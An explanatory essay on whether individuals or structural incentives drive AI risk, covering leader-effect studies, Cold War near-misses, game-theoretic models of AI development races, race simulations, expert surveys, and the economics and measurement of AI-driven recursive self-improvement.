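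To test whether leaders affect economic growth, Jones and Olken looked at leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Comparing growth before and after every change of leader wouldn't settle the question. Voters tend to remove leaders during recessions, and coups are more likely when growth is poor, so the economy may be causing the change of leader.

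They collected data on the leaders of 130 countries from 1945 to 2000. Of the 105 who died in office, they excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because political or economic trouble may provoke an assassination. Of the remaining 77 deaths, 57 had usable growth data and did not come too soon after another leader's death. For each of those 57, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

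Growth did not systematically rise or fall. This is what one would expect if death removes good leaders about as often as bad ones. The test was therefore whether the changes, in either direction, were larger than the country's ordinary fluctuations would produce. Jones and Olken calculated a statistic J, which is the observed variance of the changes divided by the variance expected if leaders have no effect. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, then

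J = 1 + θ²T/σ²,

where T is the number of years in each period, σ is the standard deviation of annual growth, and θ is the difference in annual growth that comes from one standard deviation in leader quality. They found a J of 1.312. With T at 5 years and σ at 6 percentage points, θ comes to about 1.5 percentage points a year. An economy that grew by 3.5% a year rather than 2% would be about 16% larger after a decade.

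The evidence is reasonably strong. If leaders had no effect, a result this extreme would occur about 6% of the time on this test and about 2% on a second test that makes fewer assumptions. As a check, Jones and Olken repeated the comparison for dates five and six years before the deaths and found nothing unusual.

The difference between autocracies and democracies is more informative for the dispute over structure. For the 29 autocrats, J was 1.62 and the estimated effect rose to 2.1 percentage points. For the 22 democratic leaders, J was 1.00, the value expected if leaders made no difference. Among the autocrats, the effect was strong in the nine cases without political parties and undetectable in the fifteen with them. Jones and Olken conclude that Weber was closest to the truth.

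These groups are small, and failing to detect an effect in 22 cases doesn't prove there is none. The test also can't detect a leader's influence if the successor is much the same. If democratic parties keep choosing similar people, a leader's death will change little even where the office has a lot of power. A company's board may also keep choosing similar chief executives.

It is also hard to tell which leaders mattered. Jones and Olken report that China's growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. But Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, found that average growth during a leader's tenure is by itself a nearly useless measure of the leader's contribution. They studied about 650 leaders who had served at least three years, and could distinguish the contributions of only about 45 from zero. Autocrats were not overrepresented among the 45, because growth fluctuates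 more in autocracies, which makes a leader's effect harder to detect. People who hope to make AI safer by backing a particular chief executive face a similar problem with far less data.

### Two Soviet officers

Growth over five years results from a great many decisions. By contrast, Petrov's dismissal of the false missile warning in 1983 and Arkhipov's refusal to agree to a nuclear launch in 1962 were single decisions made under extreme pressure.

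Petrov reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the attack, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. He could not have launched anything himself, but his superiors would have had only minutes to act on a warning.

Arkhipov was aboard the submarine B-59 on 27 October 1962 when American ships dropped practice depth charges to force it to surface. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow. By the usual account, which rests largely on the memory of one officer aboard, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo. On the other submarines in the group, the captain needed only the political officer's agreement to fire. On B-59, he also needed the agreement of Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, who happened to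 be aboard.

The two cases are good evidence that enormous consequences can depend on one person's judgement when an organisation leaves that person to decide quickly and with few checks. They are weaker evidence that somebody else would have decided differently. Petrov believed that his colleagues, who were professional soldiers, would have passed the alarm on. But American officers also recognised false alarms in 1979 and 1980, when a training tape and then a faulty chip produced signs of a Soviet attack. Training and independent sensors may therefore partly explain a decision that people credit to Petrov's character.

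Neither man affected how often such moments would occur, so the cases can't show that individuals control long trends. A calmer officer lowers the chance that a given false alarm ends in war, but the risk over a decade also depends on the number of false alarms. That number depends on how many missiles are ready to fire, how reliable the sensors are and how much the two sides fear a surprise attack. The world's stock of nuclear warheads kept growing until 1986.

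### Accident, misuse and structure

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) applied this kind of reasoning to AI. People usually divided the risks into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm and on one person who might have acted better. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, which arises from the incentives and conditions around a technology. To distinguish it, they ask how the level of risk would change if one agent had behaved differently, and they argue that in many situations it would hardly change. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

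One historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. The trains ran as intended, and nobody misused them. AI could have a similar effect if it helped states find one another's nuclear submarines. A state that feared losing its ability to retaliate would be under pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if every AI system worked perfectly.

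Existing structures can also make AI systems less safe. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the emergency brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

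A defender of individual responsibility can point out that federal investigators found the car's human safety driver had been looking at her phone. A more attentive driver might well have prevented this death. But replacing her would have left much of the danger in place, because the next driver would have been in the same kind of car with its brake turned off.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that the term "structural risk" will have vague boundaries if people reserve it for risks in which structural causes are especially important. Nearly every disaster has some structural cause. The term can also excuse people too easily. Uber's engineers, for example, were under pressure, but they could have left the braking system on. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, observed that "structural" suggests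 that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

### Changing the person or the payoffs

The two accounts lead to different predictions, as the six companies can illustrate. Suppose one of them appoints a manager who cares about the public and values each week of testing at $1.5 million more than it saves the company. The third week is now worth $3.5 million to her, which is more than the $3 million cost of delay, so she tests for three weeks. The industry's average rises from 2 weeks to about 2.2, but its least careful companies still test for two.

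Suppose instead that a new liability law makes each week of testing worth $1.5 million more to every company. All six test for three weeks, whoever manages them. The added value per week is the same in both cases, but the law changes testing at all six companies, while the appointment changes it at only one. This is why a structural account predicts a large effect from changing the payoffs and little from replacing a chief executive.

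Replacing an AI company's chief executive might change little for several reasons, which call for different remedies. The job may leave no room for choice because investors would dismiss anyone who accepted a delay. The board may pick a successor who thinks like the predecessor, in which case it would help to change how boards choose. Or the new chief executive may change the company, but its customers may then move to a faster rival. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, so that episode is little evidence of what a lasting successor would have done.

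An agential account predicts that replacing a company's leader will have larger effects, especially where the company has few internal constraints or a big enough lead to afford losing some sales. Jones and Olken's findings on autocrats seem to support this. Some technology founders control a majority of their companies' votes and are at least as free of internal opposition as an autocrat with a ruling party. But the comparison is limited, because customers can leave a company far more easily than citizens can leave a country.

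The accounts also lead to different predictions about companies that face the same payoffs. If structure explains most of what the companies do, they should come to behave alike whatever their leaders believe, but if their leaders' choices explain a lot, differences between the companies should persist. Each account could be right about some behaviour. For example, companies might release products at a similar pace but treat safety very differently.

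Payoffs also affect behavior only through the people who respond to them. A manager who has never heard of the liability law, or who expects nobody to enforce it, will go on testing for two weeks. Legislators also have to pass the law, and if they, too, only respond to pressure, a structural account still has to explain who changed that pressure.

### People who change the structure

The accounts are compatible if individuals have their most lasting effects by changing the conditions under which everyone else acts. There is some evidence for this at the national level. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2008) describes a later study in which Jones and Olken compared successful and failed assassination attempts on leaders. After an autocrat was assassinated, countries moved to democracy at three times the usual rate. Assassinations in democracies produced no such change. The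 earlier study found that democratic leaders have little detectable effect on growth, so an autocrat's death may reduce how much later leaders matter.

Merchant shipping in Victorian Britain is an example closer to commercial competition. Shipowners earned more from a heavily loaded ship, and insurance covered much of their loss if it sank, so careful owners lost business to careless ones. In Archer's terms, this was the conditioning. The interaction was a long campaign by Samuel Plimsoll, a member of Parliament, who wanted every ship to carry a painted line showing how deeply it could safely be loaded. When the government dropped a shipping bill in 1875, he shook his fist in the House of Commons and called members who owned ships villains, and the public took his side. The elaboration was an act of 1876 that made load lines compulsory.

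James Hall, a shipowner from Tyneside, had called for load lines before Plimsoll did, and without Plimsoll somebody else might have won the law a few years later. But more overloaded ships would have sunk in those years, so Plimsoll may have mattered a great deal to the sailors aboard them even if the law was coming anyway.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that collective rules of this kind need a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the line, a technical means of monitoring it and a credible punishment for crossing it. A painted line made monitoring easy, since anyone on the quay could see whether it was under water. But the act of 1876 let owners decide where on the hull to paint it. Parliament did not transfer that decision to officials until 1890, and it did not apply the rule to foreign ships using British ports until 1906, so for years British owners had to compete for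 cargo with foreign owners who were exempt.

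## How competition pushes developers to hurry

An AI developer can gain on its rivals by finishing sooner. Testing takes time, so a company that skips tests may release its model before a more careful rival does. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to work out when competitive pressure leads companies to take risks they would all rather avoid, and what would relieve that pressure.

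### Two developers

Suppose two companies each choose between careful and hurried development. The table gives one company's payoff for each combination.

| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 3 | 0 |
| Hurry | 4 | 2 |

Each company does better by hurrying, whether its rival is careful (4 instead of 3) or hurries too (2 instead of 0). Both therefore hurry and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation.

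If an inspector fines companies that hurry, the expected penalty, p, is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. A company that hurries then gets 4 − p against a careful rival and 2 − p against one that also hurries. If p is below 1, hurrying is still the best choice whatever the rival does. If p is 1.5, a company does better by being careful when its rival is careful (3 rather than 2.5), but still does better by hurrying when its rival hurries (0.5 rather than 0). Any penalty between 1 and 2 turns the dilemma into an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the other will. If p is above 2, being careful is the best choice whatever the rival does.

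In the assurance game, a company needs to know how confident is confident enough. Let q be the probability it gives to its rival being careful. Being careful pays 3q on average, and hurrying pays 4q + 2(1 − q) − p, so being careful is better when

q > 2 − p.

A company has to be more than 80% sure of its rival when the penalty is 1.2, but 20% is enough when the penalty is 1.8.

Better verification can change the game without a larger fine. With a fine of 6, a 10% chance of detection gives an expected penalty of only 0.6, and the dilemma remains. A 25% chance produces the assurance game, and a 40% chance makes care the best choice in every case. Verification can also raise q directly if companies learn what the inspector found at their rivals. But enforcement has to reach both companies. If only one of them faces an expected penalty of 2.5, it will be careful and get 0, while its rival hurries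 and gets 4.

A fine is only one way of changing the payoffs. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make cooperation more likely, all of which apply to this example. Trust means a high q. A shared upside means a reward larger than 3 when both companies are careful, and a shared downside means less than 2 when both hurry. Low exposure means more than 0 for being careful alone, and low advantage means less than 4 for hurrying alone. If customers distrusted hastily tested models, for instance, hurrying alone might yield only 2.5. The companies would then be in an assurance game without any fine, though each would need to be more than 80% sure that the other would be careful before it was better off being careful too.

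### Many teams and one winner

There are more than two AI developers, and each can choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

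A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 10, that extra point rarely lets a weak team overtake a strong one. If µ is 0.5, a reckless team can beat a fully careful one, no matter how skilled the careful team is.

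Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own. The simplest case is the one where nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth se to it, so it gains εse/µ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

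s = µ/(en).

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. It rises with the number of teams and with enmity, and falls as skill becomes more important.

If each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, stronger teams can afford to be more careful. They choose s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The most capable team always wins, and averaging over its possible capabilities gives a risk of

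1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1))

when µ is less than en − e + 1. For larger µ, the risk is (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ).

If everyone knows everyone's capability, what matters is the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up would have to set its safety more than Δ below the leader's. This isn't worth the added danger as long as the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses exactly that, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. The risk is

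1 − µ/(e(n + 1))

when µ is less than e. For larger µ, one has to add (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

Putting µ = 2 into these formulas gives the following risks of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
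| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race in the model is always safest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weaker still. When capabilities are public, even a very strong leader cuts its precautions if the runner-up is close behind. But making capabilities public is sometimes safer than having each team know only its own. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 42% in the first case and 56% in the second.

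Adding teams usually increases the danger. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because with more teams the winner is more likely to be capable enough to be careful. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Armstrong and colleagues still generally favor merging teams, along with building trust and agreeing on common aims.

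In this model, the dangerous information is about capability, so AI companies need not keep inspectors' reports on their precautions secret. A company that publishes its benchmark scores but keeps its safety testing private shows its rivals how close the race is without giving them a reason to trust it.

The model is also very simple. In it, the race happens once, nobody earns anything before the end, and precautions always slow developers down. In practice, testing can save time if it finds a fault that would have forced a company to withdraw its product.

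### Where regulation helps and where it harms

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds in which developers earn income along the way. They compete in pairs and, instead of calculating an equilibrium, tend to copy the strategies of developers who earn more, so successful behaviour spreads through the population.

In each round, a developer plays SAFE or UNSAFE. Playing SAFE costs c and moves it forward at speed 1, while playing UNSAFE costs nothing and moves it at a higher speed, v. The two competitors divide an income of b in proportion to their speeds, and the first to complete W rounds wins a large prize, B. A developer that always plays UNSAFE has a probability r of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has earned. Others may also discover its unsafe conduct in any round, in which case it earns nothing for that round.

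If the prize is large and near, the income along the way hardly matters. Two SAFE developers finish together and share the prize. Two UNSAFE developers also share it but finish sooner, so they earn v times as much per round if they avoid disaster. On average, the SAFE pair does better when

r > 1 − 1/v.

An UNSAFE developer facing a SAFE one takes the whole prize, though, which makes hurrying more tempting than this comparison suggests. SAFE play becomes the likelier strategy to spread only when

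r > 1 − 1/(3v).

If UNSAFE developers are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Suppose the disaster risk is 50%, which lies between them, and two SAFE developers earn 50 each per round. Two UNSAFE developers would average 37.5 each. An UNSAFE developer facing a SAFE one would average 75, and the SAFE one would get nothing. From highest to lowest, the payoffs are 75, 50, 37.5 and 0, the same order as 4, 3, 2 and 0. This is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, and a rule against hurrying would leave both developers better off.

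When the risk of disaster is above 78%, hurrying goes so badly that few developers copy it, so a rule requiring care is unnecessary. When the risk is below 33%, such a rule does harm by the model's measure. For example, at a risk of 20%, two UNSAFE developers average 60 each, and forcing both to be careful would lower each average by 10.

That last result depends heavily on whose welfare is counted. The model measures social welfare by the developers' average payoff and treats a disaster as something like a bankruptcy. Han and colleagues found that the results held when competitors shared the loss, but that version also left out people outside the race. If the disaster could kill members of the public, a 20% risk would be unacceptable however much the developers earned. The result is therefore a reasonable argument for leaving low-stakes products alone, but a poor one for treating frontier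 AI the same way.

When the prize is very far off, regulation can fail in the opposite direction. Suppose that b is 4, c is 1 and unsafe conduct is discovered half the time. Two SAFE developers earn 1 each per round, while two UNSAFE ones with a 10% disaster risk average 1.35 each. Developers still mostly play SAFE, partly because a careful company takes all the customers when its rival is caught. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such cases, for example by monitoring less. The same objection applies here, because the calculation leaves out the public's losses.

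Adding developers widens the range in which regulation helps. If the prize is near, careful behaviour no longer spreads by itself anywhere, because one UNSAFE developer in the group is enough to win. Retaliation doesn't help either, because a developer that starts out careful and then copies its rival's last move falls behind in the first round and never catches up.

A regulator who doesn't know r or v can't tell whether a rule will help or harm. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares two kinds of sanction. Sanctioning all unsafe developers reduces both harmful and useful hurrying. If regulators instead sanction only developers who volunteered to be safe and then broke that commitment, they reduce harmful hurrying without suppressing the useful kind, but this works only if enough developers have a reason to volunteer.

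In the models described so far, every developer is equally likely to compete with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts developers on networks, where each competes with and copies only its neighbours. Arranging them in a grid changed almost nothing. But when a few developers had many connections and most had few, unsafe behaviour became less common, and the range in which regulation was necessary shrank but did not disappear. Making a small number of the best-connected developers permanently SAFE also moved many others towards safety.

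This finding may not mean that regulators can concentrate on the few largest AI companies. The benefit of unequal networks largely vanished when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of connections, so the benefit depends on well-connected developers earning more. Frontier AI also has only a handful of developers, and nearly all of them compete with one another. That is closer to the original model than to a network of a thousand developers. If a leading developer is careful, the others may take its customers instead of copying it.

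Nobody has fitted these models to the behaviour of real AI companies. Han and colleagues turned to theory because data on the race were hard to get. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists the interaction of companies, users and regulators as a question for future research. The models show what follows from certain incentives, but we need other evidence to know whether people act on those incentives.

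### Simulated races and expert opinion

Some of this evidence comes from a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually form four teams, which represent the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects, and it can keep these decisions secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

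When all research was public, the companies almost always began to race, which fits Armstrong and colleagues' result on information. Company teams often told governments how important safety was while neglecting it themselves. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI the option to wait because of safety concerns, but no team took it.

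In a few games, the players agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research resources defected. In quite a few games, the side that was losing the race attacked the leader to stop it. The best outcomes came when the players recognised the problem early, built trust over several years and agreed on strict verification.

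These results are a poor basis for a forecast. They come from the recollections of three facilitators, who also designed the game and co-wrote the paper, and who filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The facilitators designed the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The players were mostly people already interested in AI, and nobody ran the same game under different rules for comparison.

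The players' refusal to wait is also limited as evidence because a player who deploys a dangerous system on the last turn only loses a game. A real chief executive has a family and a reputation to consider and might be more cautious, but she would also have investors and billions of dollars at stake. The games are better evidence that informed people can easily talk themselves into racing than of how often real leaders would do so.

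Expert opinion gives some idea of how serious the problem is. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

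One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning that companies or states in a race release unsafe systems. Its average severity was among the highest. The experts gave it an average 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations continued their existing practices, and 7% if governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. This was one of the largest reductions in the study. Saeri and colleagues point out that risks with high estimates have more room to fall, so the reduction doesn't necessarily mean the experts think racing is unusually easy to restrain.

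These figures are beliefs, not measured frequencies. The participants were specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than other experts, and each rated only the risks they knew about. A loss of $100 billion is a far lower threshold than a million deaths, so 16.6% is not an estimate of the chance of mass death. The definition of the risk already includes the claim that racing makes unsafe releases more likely, so the survey can't confirm that claim.

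Saeri and colleagues raise the concern that competition gives AI developers a reason to press governments for weaker rules, which complicates the case for penalties. The experts held developers and governments mainly responsible for dealing with the risks. In the example of the two companies, each might find it cheaper to lobby for a smaller fine than to become careful.

### Racing at a high risk

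According to the "suicide region" argument, rival states may build a powerful AI even when doing so has a negative expected value even for the state that wins. The suicide region is the set of conditions in which this happens. A catastrophe would harm both states whoever caused it, so a state that expects its rival to go ahead gains no safety by holding back. Its choice can then affect only who wins if there is no catastrophe.

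For example, suppose that winning is worth 10 to a state, losing 0 and a catastrophe −100. The risk of catastrophe is 20% whoever builds the AI. A state that holds back while its rival builds can expect −20. If it joins the race with an even chance of winning, it can expect 0.8 × 5 − 20, or −16. Joining is therefore better if the rival is building, although both states would get 0 if neither built anything.

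The argument depends on two assumptions, both open to doubt. The first is that joining the race adds little to the danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, another competitor usually increases the danger, and in this example the state would do better to stay out if joining raised the risk from 20% to more than about 24%. The second is that the rival will build whatever happens. If the rival held back, building alone would bring 0.8 × 10 − 20, or −12, which is worse than the 0 from both holding back.

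With these numbers, the two states are in an assurance game, in which each would hold back if it were sure the other would too. Below a risk of about 9%, a state gains by building while the other holds back, so an agreement to hold back would need penalties to last. Above that level, reliable verification might be enough. There is therefore some hope for agreements on the most dangerous systems, provided both states believe the risk is that high. A state that thinks the risk is 2% will still expect to gain by building alone.

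Hostility between states makes agreement harder. A state that thinks a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe has more to gain by racing, and will demand more proof before it trusts the other side. Some American officials and Chinese commentators talk about AI in roughly this way, though public statements may exaggerate what governments privately believe.

### Whether there is a finish line

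The strongest pressure in these models comes from a prize that goes to whoever finishes first. Critics of the race metaphor object that AI development has no finish line. A company that releases the best model leads for a few weeks or months before another company releases a better one. Many companies and countries competed to develop electricity, but nobody won a race to it. Even in Intelligence Rising, more than one team often reached radically transformative AI on the final turn. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could itself encourage developers to neglect safety.

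The objection matters because companies that expect to keep competing can punish one another for hurrying. Suppose the two companies in the first example play repeatedly, and each is careful until the other hurries, then always hurries. A company that hurries first gets 4 instead of 3 in that round, but 2 instead of 3 in every later round. Being careful is therefore worthwhile if the company expects at least one more round on average, which is true when the chance of another round is always at least 50%. No fine is necessary, but each company must be able to see what the other did. The threat of retaliation won't deter either company if both believe that the next model will decide everything.

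Still, competition can make companies hurry even if nobody can win for good. The manager who loses $3 million in sales for every week of testing loses it either way. The critics are right that "race" poorly describes most of today's competition, in which several companies sell similar products and none stays ahead for long. Their argument is weaker if they mean that no company could ever gain a permanent lead. If a leading company's AI systems sped up its research more than its rivals could speed up theirs, a lead of a few months might grow until nobody could catch up.

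## How AI that builds AI changes the pace

Whether a lead of a few months could grow in this way depends on how much AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable ones, which then do the same. Amodei uses "full recursive self-improvement" for a model that builds its successor with no human involvement. Freedom Bunker reported that he considers this dangerous and ill-advised for any company, and thinks AI can't do it yet but may be able to soon. A partial version, in which people and AI systems do the research together, is already under way, and researchers have begun to measure it.

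### Two loops

To improve a model, researchers think of changes to the training method, write code for them, test them on a small model, and put the ones that work into the next full training run. AI systems can help at every step. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff began by copying short pieces of code from chatbots and later gave whole files to coding agents. A better model can do more of the research on the next model, which makes that one better still.

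Revenue creates another loop. A more capable model attracts more customers, and its developer spends the revenue on chips and data to train an even more capable one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that this already happens within single companies, although AI has had little measurable effect on whole economies. They expect economic loops to be slower than the research loop. A company can copy an improved program in seconds, but manufacturing chips and building data centres takes much longer.

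A company can interrupt the research loop by keeping a new model away from its researchers, having people check the model's work before anyone builds on it, rationing the compute for experiments, or delaying the next training run. The revenue loop stops if the company doesn't sell the model, if investors lose confidence, or if there are no chips or electricity to buy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Stopping sales is less effective than it seems, because AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment. A company that stops selling a model can keep buying chips as long as its investors expect sales to resume.

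Interrupting one loop does not stop the other. A company that withholds a model from the public for safety reasons gives up revenue, but its researchers can still use the model to build the next one. Rules that apply only when a model goes on sale therefore do not affect the faster loop.

### When progress feeds itself

Cunningham and colleagues begin with a standard equation for research, from the economist Charles Jones. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when researchers find a way to reach the same capability with half the compute. On one measure, the cost of matching GPT-2, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Let R be research effort. In suitable units, efficiency rises at the rate

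dA/dt = R^λ A^(1 − β).

The constant λ describes how much extra research effort helps. It is below 1 if, for example, additional researchers often duplicate one another's work. β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, R^λ / A^β. When β is positive, this rate falls as efficiency rises unless research effort rises too.

The returns parameter, r = λ/β, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort when growth is steady. If r is 0.5, a field has to double its effort twice to double its efficiency once.

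Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth speeds up if r is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1. For example, suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. The fifth doubling then takes about five months if r is 1.3, and about two years and four months if r is 0.7.

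At r = 1.3, the equation also predicts infinitely many doublings in a little over five years. That is impossible, so the equation must become inaccurate at some point, but nobody knows when. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for this runaway case and call growth above the threshold "self-sustaining acceleration". The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an explosion. By this reasoning he was too confident, because full automation with r below 1 would produce a burst of progress that then died down.

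AI systems don't yet do all the research, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration needs two more terms:

r × (rise in research effort from added capability) × (rise in capability from added efficiency) > 1.

The product on the left is the strength of the loop, or how much of each gain comes back in the next round. If it is 0.5, a 10% improvement made by people leads to a further 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, adding up to 20%. A loop of this strength would double the pace of progress, but only while people kept adding researchers and chips. With a strength above 1, progress would keep accelerating even if they added none. The revenue loop adds to the total, so the two loops together could exceed 1 even if neither would alone.

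This difference matters for steering because freezing the inputs would make progress fade only while the loops are below the threshold. Above it, a freeze might slow the acceleration but would come too late to stop it.

### What could hold the loop back

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If a company doubled its AI researchers but not its chips, each idea would wait longer to be tested. Better judgement could partly make up for this, because researchers who choose experiments well run fewer that fail. One attempt to measure how far researchers can replace compute was inconclusive. Some improvements also work well only in very large training runs, so a better method may be of little use until the company has more compute.

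Human review sets another limit. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, including two in which people check the results. If AI does the other eight weeks' work ten times as fast, the project takes 2.8 weeks. However fast the AI becomes, the project will never take less than two weeks. This limit is the easiest one for a company to remove, and a company in a close race has a reason to do so.

Ideas may also run out faster than AI can find them. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research. Some improvements also have a ceiling. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, tuning it can at most double its speed. AI could therefore quickly make all the easy improvements to one part of the training process, causing a spurt of progress, and then have to wait for slower progress elsewhere. A shortage of good data could have the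 same effect.

Acceleration may also be limited to some capabilities. The research loop needs AI that is good at AI research, which involves many tasks that a computer can check, such as making a program run faster. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could improve quickly at software and mathematics but slowly at messier work. This would limit the economic effects, but not necessarily the danger, because a computer can also check whether a hacking attempt has succeeded.

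### Measuring the speed-up

Code is the easiest output to count. In the second quarter of 2026, people at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. However, coding is only part of research. Suppose it used to take half of a researcher's time, and that she needs both code and other work to produce results. In a common economic model, her total output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that all the models it tried implied that output more than doubled. These estimates assume that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is generous for code written by AI.

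Asking researchers how much AI helps them is less reliable. In a trial with experienced open-source programmers in early 2025, METR (2026) found that AI tools made tasks take 19% longer. In a later trial, returning participants took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR believes that AI was probably speeding programmers up by late 2025, and that the trial may have missed some of the people and tasks it helped most. It also warns that programmers' estimates of their own speed-up can be quite wrong. In a review of Anthropic's risk report from February 2026, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey offered little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

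Another approach is to track how much of the research AI systems lead. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data. It suggests that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that automation would plausibly be almost complete by the end of that year. The extrapolation is a reasonable warning but a weak forecast, because the last tasks to be automated are likely to be the hardest.

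Code and the share of work that Claude leads don't show whether the loop is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that the loop sustains itself if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, raises research effort by about 15%. Efficiency and research effort had both been tripling each year, so the researchers set r at 1, meaning that 1% more research effort improves efficiency by 1%. A 1% improvement in efficiency adds about 0.065 of a point to the index. At 15% per point, that raises research effort by about 1%, which improves efficiency by another 1%. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

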